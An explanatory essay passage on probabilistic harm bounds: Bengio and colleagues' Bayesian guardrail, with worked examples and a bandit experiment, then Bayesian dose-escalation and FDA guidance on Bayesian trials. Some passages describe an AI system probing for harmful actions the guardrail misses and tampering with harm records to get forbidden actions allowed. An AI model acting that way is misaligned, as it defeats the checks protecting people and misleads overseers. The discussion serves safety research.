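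The next step uses Ville's inequality (1939). If a supermartingale is never negative, its chance of ever reaching k times its starting value is at most 1/k. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share whose price doesn't rise on average. If the price had more than a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 times its starting value, you could buy the share, sell it at that point and profit on average, which is impossible.

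Setting k to 1/δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

qₜ > δ · q₀ for every t

At δ = 0.05, there is therefore at least a 95% chance that the true theory's posterior probability always stays above a twentieth of its prior probability. The proof does not require independent observations, so the result applies to a system whose actions affect what it observes. The bound also holds in all rounds at once, so the system can check it any number of times.

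### The cautious set

The guardrail needs a set that includes every theory with at least this much probability. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a running total of their probabilities. A theory belongs to the set if its probability is at least α times the total up to and including it. The total never exceeds 1, so every theory with a probability of at least α qualifies. If α is less than δq₀, the true theory stays in the set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. While it does, the true risk cannot exceed the highest risk under any theory in the set.

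Here is an example with five theories:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Risk of harm | Probability divided by running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.1% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 2% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 15% | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 40% | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 90% | 0.010 |

With α = 0.05, the set contains the first three theories, and the guardrail uses a risk of 15%. With α = 0.1, the set contains only two theories, and the guardrail uses 2%, which is lower than the posterior average of 3.7%. If α is too large, the guardrail can therefore be less cautious than one that uses the posterior average.

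Neither value of α gives a 95% guarantee here. If the five theories started with equal priors of 0.2, that guarantee would require α to be below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. With α that low, the set includes all five theories, and the guardrail uses 90% because of a theory to which the system assigns a probability of 1%.

Suppose the guardrail allows an action only if the highest risk in the set is at most L. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, no allowed action has a true risk above L. This is high-probability safety with a fixed limit on risk instead of a comparison with the default. Harm can still happen by chance, but over T actions its total probability is at most δ + TL. For 25 actions, with δ = 5% and L = 0.1%, this bound is 7.5%.

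### What the conditions require

The proof needs three conditions. The theories must be countable, meaning they could be listed one after another, even if the list never ended. The true theory must have a positive prior probability. And α must be less than δ times that probability.

A designer who doesn't know which theory is true usually doesn't know its prior probability either, so the choice of α determines which theories the guarantee covers. With α at one in a million and δ at 5%, it covers every theory with a prior above 1 in 50,000. If any one of these theories is true, the guarantee holds without averaging over the prior. The prior still matters because it determines how small α has to be.

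The first two conditions exclude the uniform prior on a success rate in the 20-trial example, because that prior spreads its probability over a continuous range and so gives each exact rate probability zero. The designer could instead use a list of rates, such as 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01, but that list would not include a true rate of 0.453.

The limit on qₜ can't be improved in general. Bengio and colleagues show this with two theories that disagree only about the first observation. One outcome of that observation is certain under the false theory but has probability δ under the true one. Every later observation is a fair coin flip under both theories. If the true theory has a prior of 1% and δ is 5%, there is a 5% chance that its posterior probability falls to about 0.05% after the first observation and stays there.

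A simpler bound, which doesn't need the cautious set, takes the highest product of a theory's posterior probability and its risk of harm, and divides it by δq₀. This bound is also valid, but nearly useless in practice. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ = 0.05, dividing by δq₀ multiplies the highest product by 20,480, so the bound is usually far above 100%.

### With independent data, the bound arrives late

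Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that needs no α or δ when observations are independent. If the theories all make different predictions and the true one has a positive prior, its posterior probability approaches 1. The true theory is therefore the most probable one from some number of observations N onward.

The guardrail uses the risk under a single cautious theory, the one with the highest product of posterior probability and risk. In the five-theory example, this is theory 4, with a product of 0.03 × 0.40 = 0.012, so the guardrail uses a risk of 40%. Once N has passed, the cautious theory's posterior probability is no higher than the true theory's. Since its product is at least as high as the true theory's, its risk must be at least as high as the true risk.

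The system has no way to detect when N has passed, and before then the bound can fail badly. Suppose the system gives 99% probability to a theory with a 1% risk of harm and 1% probability to a theory with a 50% risk. Multiplying each theory's probability by its risk gives 0.0099 and 0.005. The guardrail uses the risk from the theory with the larger product, which is 1%. If the second theory is true, the guardrail understates the risk by a factor of 50.

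The size of N depends on how much the theories' predictions differ. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a rival theory puts the chance at 50%. Each toss multiplies the odds favoring the true theory over the rival by a geometric mean of about 1.02, so it takes about 150 tosses to go from equal odds to 20 to 1. N can be far larger if the theories differ only in rare situations.

### The exploding bandit

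Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a bandit with 10 arms that can explode. The system can see which of 10 features each arm has. A hidden list determines which features add 1 to an arm's average reward. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, and the system initially treats them as equally likely. The actual reward is the average plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.

If a reward exceeds a threshold E, the bandit explodes and the agent dies. The experiment sets E to the best arm's average reward, so each pull of that arm has a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The chance is 16% for an arm whose average is 1 lower and 2.3% for an arm whose average is 2 lower. The agent tends to choose arms with a high expected reward, which are also the most dangerous. If it expects one arm's reward to be 2 higher than another's, it is about 2.7 times as likely to choose the first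 arm.

An episode lasts up to 25 steps, and the experiment ran 10,000 episodes with four guardrails:

- the posterior average, which blocks an arm if its average risk under the posterior is above the limit
- the cautious set, which uses the highest risk in the set
- the single cautious theory from the proof for independent data
- a "cheating" guardrail that knows the true theory

If a guardrail blocks all ten arms, the episode ends, so too much caution reduces the agent's reward. The single cautious theory has no guarantee here, because the agent's choices depend on earlier results and two different lists can predict the same rewards.

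With the cheating guardrail, the agent never died when the limit was low enough, but it died moderately often with a limit of 10%. The guardrail's risk values were correct, so those deaths came from the limit, which allows the agent to use arms that explode 2.3% of the time. An agent that uses such an arm 25 times dies in 44% of episodes. If every action carried the full 10% risk, it would die in 93% of them.

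For the cautious set to have a 95% guarantee, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. At the start, a set with such a small α contains all 1,024 theories. Suppose E is 5, the guardrail is given this value, and an arm has five features. The arm's posterior average risk is 4.8%, so the posterior-average guardrail allows it at a limit of 10%. But under the theory that all five features count, the risk is 50%, so the cautious set blocks it. At first, the cautious set allows only arms with three features or fewer. About 15% of the time, ten randomly drawn arms include none with so few features, so the episode would end before the first choice.

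Because arms share features, the agent can use results from the allowed arms to gradually rule out theories about the others. This is slow when α is small. If a theory overestimates the average reward of the arm in use by 1, removing it from the set takes roughly 20 trials of that arm, and an episode has 25 steps. With α = 0.1, it takes about five trials. A moderate α therefore lets the agent earn more, but it loses the guarantee, and the posterior average can then be the safer choice, as in the five-theory example.

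### Does the true theory have any prior probability?

The most serious objection is that the guarantee doesn't apply if the true theory isn't on the list. Suppose a coin is fair, heads means harm, and the only theories are that heads comes up 60% or 40% of the time. With α = 0.01, the 60% theory drops out once there have been 12 more tails than heads. This is certain to happen eventually, and in half of all runs it happens within about 320 tosses. The guardrail then uses a risk of 40% when the true risk is 50%. Bengio and colleagues use a coin like this to show that the posterior never stops swinging between near-certainty in one wrong theory and near-certainty in the other.

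*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on the paper, argues that the condition is circular. To check that the list contains the truth, a designer would have to know that the system's picture of the world is adequate, which the guarantee was supposed to establish. The commentary is a weak source because the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against text written by language models, but the argument deserves an answer.

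The objection is too strong as a general claim, because it is possible to know that the truth is on a list without knowing which item it is. For example, an engineer may have good reason to think that a motor follows one of a thousand known response curves, and the bound is useful even if the engineer doesn't know which one. But nobody has a list like that for an AI system that may face any situation, so the objection is much harder to answer in that case.

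One response is to make the list of theories as broad as possible. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, allow theories of any length in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code, with a prior that favours short ones. They argue that this list would include every known scientific model.

However, a broad list of theories makes the guardrail extremely cautious. If the shortest description of the true theory takes 1,000 bits, its prior could be about 1 in 10³⁰¹, and α would have to be smaller still. Another theory could agree with the truth about everything except one untried action, which it predicts will be deadly. If this exception adds 20 bits to the description, the theory is about a millionth as probable as the true one. No observation made before someone tries the action can change that ratio, so the theory stays in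 the cautious set and the guardrail blocks the action. The same argument applies to every untried action.

Bengio lists overcaution as an open question in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024). The 2026 paper includes a requirement that would partly address it, though it serves a different purpose there. Future events must follow mechanisms that already operated in the past, which would rule out a theory in which the laws of nature change tomorrow. But a new drug could still be deadly through a familiar mechanism, so the guardrail would need evidence about that drug.

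Bengio and colleagues also suggest using partial theories, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong before a risky decision. The system would then not need one theory that is right about everything. They leave the proof of a bound based on partial theories to future work.

### Finding the worst plausible theory

In the exploding bandit example, the guardrail can go through all 1,024 theories one by one. With a realistic number of theories, it would have to approximate the posterior, for instance with a neural network trained to estimate it quickly. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the cautious set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

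Rare theories make the highest risk harder to estimate than the average. If a guardrail draws theories at random from the posterior, it needs about 60,000 draws for a 95% chance of seeing a theory with a probability of 0.00005. Missing that theory hardly affects the average, but it could reduce the highest risk the guardrail finds from 90% to 1%. Bengio and colleagues propose methods to search specifically for theories in which the action is harmful, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

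An AI system that proposes actions may also learn which ones the guardrail wrongly allows. Suppose the guardrail misses 1 harmful action in 1,000. If the system tries 10,000 harmful variations of a plan, about ten will get through, and one is enough to cause harm. The theorem doesn't cover these errors, because it assumes an exact posterior.

Experiments with language models suggest that better prediction alone won't solve these problems. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) doesn't test the harm bound, but it tests guardrails of the same general type, which use a model of the world to predict the results of an agent's actions. Relying more heavily on the predictions did not steadily improve safety. Using them to restrict the agent's actions sometimes helped, but the benefit varied between models and environments. It could also reduce the number of tasks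 the agent completed, and it needed much more computation.

### When the record of harm is wrong

The system learns about harm from records, which somebody could falsify. An AI system might do this itself if doing so made forbidden actions look acceptable. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories, one of when harm occurs and one of when the records show harm. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make the same predictions, so no data can change the ratio of their probabilities. For example, if the first theory starts out a third as probable as the second, it stays a third as probable.

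The data consist of records, so after the first false record they fit the second theory better. The theory about actual harm may then drop out of the cautious set, and the guardrail would start to allow harm that nobody records.

The proposed solution is to count tampering with the records as a form of harm. Before any tampering occurs, the theory about actual harm still keeps its probability. If α is small enough to keep that theory in the set, the guardrail can block the first attempt. This works only if the theory correctly predicts which actions would corrupt the records, which the system has to learn without having seen any tampering.

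### From the bound back to the posterior

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites the harm bound and proposes a "Scientist AI" that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own. The 2026 paper develops this proposal with a system that learns to approximate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language, including statements about harm. If p is the probability of harm, a guardrail withholds an answer when releasing it would raise the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a set amount or more compared with giving no answer. For example, a rise in p from 0.1% to 0.2% increases the log-odds by 0.69.

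This guardrail uses the posterior average risk instead of the highest risk in a cautious set. In the committee example, that average is 5%. Bengio and colleagues say that safety in the 2026 paper is relative to the posterior, not the truth, and they leave open whether the posterior would account for the relevant dangers. In this respect, the newer proposal is closer to Bayesian safety than the 2024 bound.

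The 2026 paper also has a high-probability result, but it bounds the chance that training produces a predictor that is dangerous even behind the guardrail. The bound is the product of two numbers. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, among those that fit the target about equally well. The other is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. The paper argues that the product should be small, because a dangerous predictor would have to make many coordinated errors that training wouldn't reward. But it also says neither number can be calculated directly in practice.

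The argument also assumes that a guardrail with the exact posterior would keep the total risk low over a whole deployment. Checking each answer separately doesn't ensure this. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01, and the effects added up, a risk of one in a million would become about 2%.

*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) also uses Ville's inequality, but without a prior or a list of theories, and applies it to language models that may answer a question or abstain. Each candidate confidence threshold for answering has a score, which rises after a correct answer, falls after a wrong one and doesn't change after an abstention. If the error rate at a threshold is at or above the target, the score doesn't rise on average, so the score is unlikely ever to become large. A large score is therefore evidence that the error rate at that threshold is below the target.

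With a target error rate of 10% and one possible setting, a correct answer multiplies the score by 1.1 and a wrong one by 0.1. A score that starts at 1 needs 32 correct answers in a row to reach 20, the level required for δ = 5% with a single threshold. The method requires checking whether each answer was right, and unsafe thresholds are detected from the errors they allow. That is reasonable for questions with checkable answers, but not for an action that could kill someone the first time it goes wrong.

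## Which guarantee do drug trials ask for?

Drug trials use both kinds of guarantee. When a cancer drug is first tested on people, doctors often choose each patient's dose with a rule based on beliefs, and statisticians check the rule by simulating trials in which the truth is fixed. When a company later seeks approval, regulators usually limit the chance of a false positive under a fixed truth. In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a draft that would let a posterior probability replace that limit in some trials.

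### Finding the highest tolerable dose

The first trial of a cancer drug traditionally looks for the maximum tolerated dose, or MTD. Doctors choose an acceptable rate of severe side effects, often about a third of patients, and the MTD is the highest dose that keeps side effects within that rate. Nobody knows this dose at the start. Each patient is an agent in the sense used so far. A dose that is too low can also harm her, because it may do nothing against her cancer.

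The most common design, called 3 + 3, uses no model. Doctors give a dose to three patients and move to a higher dose if none has a severe reaction. If one does, they treat three more at the same dose and increase it only if none of those three has a severe reaction.

Babb, Rogatko and Zacks proposed a Bayesian alternative in 1998, called escalation with overdose control (EWOC). It assumes that the chance of a severe reaction at dose x follows a logistic curve:

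p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − β₁x)), with β₁ > 0

If r is the acceptable rate, the MTD is the dose γ at which p(γ) = r:

γ = ( ln(r/(1 − r)) − β₀ ) / β₁

The designer puts a prior on γ and on the reaction rate at the lowest dose. As *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach* points out, these two quantities mean more to clinicians than β₀ and β₁ do. After each patient or small group, the system updates the prior and recommends the highest dose x that satisfies

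Pr( γ < x | data ) ≤ δ

This is posterior-probability safety, with a fixed limit on toxicity instead of a default arm. The usual δ is 0.25, which *Pharmacokinetic Measurements in Dose Finding Model Guided by Escalation with Overdose Control* (2024) takes from the 1998 paper. A trial of the lung-cancer drug ceritinib, described in *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs*, also used 0.25.

The rule allows a 25% chance of an overdose. A much smaller δ would keep most patients on doses too weak to help them. With a continuous range of doses, the dose the rule picks also minimizes expected loss if each milligram above the MTD counts three times as much as each milligram below it (0.75/0.25 = 3).

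### One update with numbers

Suppose a drug has four dose levels and the acceptable rate is one third. To keep the arithmetic short, the designer considers only four possible curves and gives each a prior probability of 25%.

| If the MTD is | Reactions at level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| level 1 | 30% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| level 2 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 65% |
| level 3 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
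| level 4 | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |

The first three patients get level 1 and none has a severe reaction. The probability of this result under the four curves is 0.7³, 0.8³, 0.9³ and 0.95³, or 0.343, 0.512, 0.729 and 0.857. Dividing each by their sum gives posterior probabilities of 14%, 21%, 30% and 35%. Level 2 is too high only if the MTD is level 1. The probability of that is 14%, so the rule allows level 2. Level 3 is too high under either of the first two curves, which have a total probability of 35%. This is above the rule's limit, so the next three patients get level 2.

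If one of the first three patients had reacted, the posterior would have been 37%, 32%, 20% and 11%, and the next group would have stayed at level 1. A rule based on averages would have moved up, because the posterior average reaction rate at level 2 would have been 33.1%, just under a third. An older Bayesian design, the continual reassessment method, picks the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target, so its basic form would also have moved up. *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials* reports that Babb, Rogatko and Zacks developed EWOC partly because the continual reassessment method exposed more patients to toxic doses.

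### Testing the rule at fixed truths

Before a trial starts, statisticians want to know its operating characteristics, meaning how the design performs over many repetitions when the true curve is fixed. They choose a curve, simulate thousands of trials and count how many patients get too much or too little of the drug, then repeat this for other curves. This tests for the kind of guarantee in condition C, but only for the curves they choose.

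The small example has few enough outcomes to add up exactly, without a simulation. Suppose the trial always starts at level 1 and treats four groups of three patients. The last row uses a true curve steeper than any the designer considered.

| True reaction rates | MTD | Patients above the MTD | At the MTD | Below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 50%, 65%, 80% | level 1 | 21.2% | 78.8% | 0 |
| 20%, 30%, 50%, 65% | level 2 | 8.5% | 31.9% | 59.6% |
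| 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% | level 3 | 0 | 20.2% | 79.8% |
| 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% | level 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 10%, then 50% or more | level 1 | 39.7% | 60.3% | 0 |

*GUIP1*, which describes software for these trials, says that EWOC keeps the expected proportion of patients above the MTD at or below δ. That is correct if the expectation is over the prior. Here the average over the four equally likely curves is 7.4%. For a single true curve, the expected proportion can exceed δ even when the model contains that curve. In the first row, the second group gets a dose above the MTD in 34% of trials.

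The last row is worse because the low reaction rate at level 1 leads the system to a wrong conclusion about level 2. Under every curve the system considers, a rate that low at level 1 means that level 2 is tolerable.

The prior has no curve in which even level 1 is too toxic, so the system gives that case a probability of zero. If it were true, all 12 patients would get an overdose. The original EWOC prior has the same gap. *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials* reports that Babb and colleagues suggested a uniform prior for the MTD between the lowest and highest doses in the trial, which rules out an MTD below the lowest dose. Designers can add a separate stopping rule, such as one in *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics* that ends the trial after three severe reactions in a row.

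The fourth row shows that caution can rule out a dose even when the drug is well tolerated. If none of the first nine patients has a severe reaction, the posterior probability that level 4 is too high is still 32%, so nobody in a trial of 12 can receive level 4.

#### A dispute over two designs

In June 2012, the FDA rejected a proposal to use EWOC in a trial and required accelerated titration, a variation of 3 + 3. Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues (2015) responded with *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration*, a large simulation study in which accelerated titration had poor operating characteristics relative to all three versions of EWOC tested. They also say that the standard 3 + 3 design has always treated fewer patients at the best doses than its competitors.

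Rogatko is one of EWOC's inventors, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. The results of such studies also depend heavily on which true curves are simulated. A statistician who simulated only the middle three rows of the table would never see more than 8.5% of patients above the MTD.

A simulation can also leave out something that matters in real patients. *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2010) uses a trial of the drug ABR-217620 to show the effect of omitting an important predictor of toxicity from the dosing model. Many patients have severe side effects, and a significant proportion get doses that are too low.

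### An overdose for whom?

EWOC defines an overdose by the population's reaction rate, not by what a particular patient can tolerate. About a third of patients given exactly the MTD have a severe reaction, but none of them counts as overdosed. The limit on δ is therefore a poor guide to one patient's chance of harm. In the example, after three patients at level 1 have no reaction, the posterior chance that the next patient reacts at level 2 is 23%.

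*Retrospective analysis of a fatal dose-finding trial* (2020) instead models each patient as having her own tolerated dose. It examines a trial of the drug AFM11 in which patient 17 died. The sixth group in that trial started at 130 ng/kg a week and stepped up to 400. The analysis fits a model to results from only the first five groups, then calculates the probability of each grade of side effect for two hypothetical new patients, one on the starting dose and one on the full dose. It concludes that more realistic priors and modelling might have led to a safer trial. Although the analysis was done after the death, the calculation used only data that the doctors had before they treated the sixth group.

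### What regulators require

Regulators are fairly flexible about dose-finding rules because later trials will check the results. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is a draft from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which develops common standards for drug regulators. It mainly covers trials meant to confirm that a drug works. In a dose-escalation trial, the protocol may only need to describe general principles for changing the dose. Doctors can weigh the model's recommendation against other information, such as side effects too mild to count as severe reactions. Any monitoring plan must still protect the participants.

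Confirmatory trials determine which treatment future patients will get, so the main concern is approving a drug that doesn't work. Regulators usually address this by limiting the Type I error rate, the chance that a trial succeeds when the true effect is zero. The FDA's default limit is 2.5%, and if a trial tests several outcomes, the limit applies to the chance of at least one false positive.

FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) describes how a Bayesian trial could meet or depart from this default. It is a draft and not binding. A typical Bayesian trial succeeds if

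Pr( d > a | data ) > c

where d is the drug's true effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and c is the required probability. The draft has three ways to choose a and c.

#### Calibrating to the error rate

The company can set a to zero and choose c so that the Type I error rate stays within 2.5%. The FDA says this may suit trials that use Bayesian methods to run a complicated adaptive design rather than to bring in outside data. It may also suit trials whose prior expresses no relevant knowledge.

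In the earlier example with 20 trials and a uniform prior, c = 0.975 requires 15 successes. An option that succeeds exactly half the time reaches 15 in 2.1% of runs, so the posterior rule already meets the limit. But if the designer adds a check after 10 trials with the same c, the option can also pass with 9 successes in 10, and the error rate rises to 2.7%. Raising c to 0.99 lowers it to 1.5%.

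More complicated designs need simulations to estimate the Type I error rate. ICH suggests at least 100,000 repetitions per scenario, which gives a standard error of about 0.05 percentage points when the rate is 2.5%. It also notes that nobody can simulate every set of background conditions consistent with a useless drug. A simulated error rate is therefore weaker evidence than a proof that covers every θ.

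#### Reading the posterior directly

If the prior accurately summarises what was known before the trial, the FDA would allow decisions based on the posterior. A posterior probability of 98% that the drug works means a 2% probability that it doesn't, and the FDA and the company decide whether 2% is small enough. This option is mainly for trials that borrow data from earlier studies. For example, a trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, borrowed data from a smaller earlier trial, and the FDA approved the product in 2022.

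The company still has to report how the design would perform, but it can average over plausible priors. For example, it can report the share of successful simulated trials in which the drug worked. The FDA also asks for pessimistic priors and for simulations in which the prior conflicts with the data, including some where the drug has no effect. Under the draft, the company thus still tests the design at the most important fixed truth, a drug with no effect, but the false positive rate there doesn't have to be below 2.5%.

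#### Weighing the consequences

The third option sets the threshold by considering benefits and risks. In the fullest version of this option, the company assigns one loss to approving a useless drug and another to rejecting a good one, then minimises the expected loss. This is the closest of the three to Bayesian safety because it takes into account the size of a mistake as well as its probability.

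### Why borrowing forces a choice

A trial in children that borrows adult data shows why the first two options can conflict. Suppose an adult trial estimated an effect two standard errors above zero. The children's trial has the same size and precision, and succeeds if the posterior probability of a benefit is above 97.5%. The designer can discount the adult data by giving each adult a fraction of the weight given to each child.

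| Weight of each adult | Result needed in children, in standard errors | Chance of success if the drug has no effect in children | Chance of success if the effect equals the adult estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 | 2.5% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 8.1% | 73% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 22% | 89% |

If the adult data get full weight, they alone give a 97.7% probability that the drug benefits children, so it meets the standard before any child takes it. The FDA warns of this problem and recommends giving the adult data less weight.

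Calibrating the last two rows to 2.5% would mean requiring 1.96 standard errors in the children's trial again. The chance of success would fall back to 52%, so in this model a company can't keep the usual error rate and also benefit from the adult data.

The FDA advises against using the Type I error rate to measure how much a trial borrows from earlier data. One reason is that the calculation assumes the drug has no effect, but the company borrowed the data because they suggest it has one. Another is that some methods borrow less when the new results disagree with the old, so the error rate alone doesn't fully describe the borrowing.

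### Should the error rate have the final say?

Bayesian critics argue that the Type I error rate measures the wrong thing. Suppose 10% of the drugs in confirmatory trials work, trials detect those 80% of the time, and the Type I error rate is 2.5%. Then 22% of the successful trials are for drugs that don't work. If half the drugs work, the figure is 3%. The Type I error rate is the same in both cases, but a patient deciding whether to take an approved drug would care about the difference. The blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) calls it discouraging that the FDA's first proposed approach is calibration to Type I error. It cites an example by the statistician Frank Harrell in which mixing Bayesian and frequentist reasoning leads to a mess.

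The argument for error rates is that they don't depend on the prior being right. ICH notes that a misspecified prior can leave false positives uncontrolled. This is a greater concern when the company seeking approval also proposes the prior, because it could select favourable studies. The FDA tries to prevent this by requiring companies to say in advance how they will choose their sources, and to explain any they leave out. In *Perspectives on Bayesian statistics in regulatory decision making*, Van de Ven asks a related question about fairness, which is how regulators can test drugs equally severely when companies use different methods.

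Both arguments are sound, and which matters more depends on the evidence behind the prior. Several well-run trials of the same drug in similar patients can justify reading a posterior directly. The children's trial is a harder case because it is partly meant to find out whether adult results apply to children. A prior that assumes they do can't settle that question, and the 8.1% or 22% in the table is the risk of being wrong about it.

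Regulators haven't agreed on an answer. ICH labels its section on Bayesian methods "not fully harmonized". The European Medicines Agency's *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) lists as an open question how to assess error control without the traditional methods. According to DIA Global Forum's *Solving the Challenge of Limited Data*, the agency is developing its position during 2026 and 2027.

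Practice also varies within the FDA. The January draft comes from its drug and biologics centres, and the device centre hasn't adopted it. HLC's *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says the device centre has recently seemed more comfortable with Bayesian designs that a company can also justify by their error rates.

The 2.5% limit may also become less strict. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026) reports that a revised FDA draft from June allows some flexibility for results that miss the limit. The same draft shifts the focus from two confirmatory trials to one trial with supporting evidence. Two independent trials of a useless drug, each with a 2.5% error rate, would both succeed about once in 1,600 attempts, compared with once in 40 for a single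 trial. The supporting evidence would have to make up for that difference.
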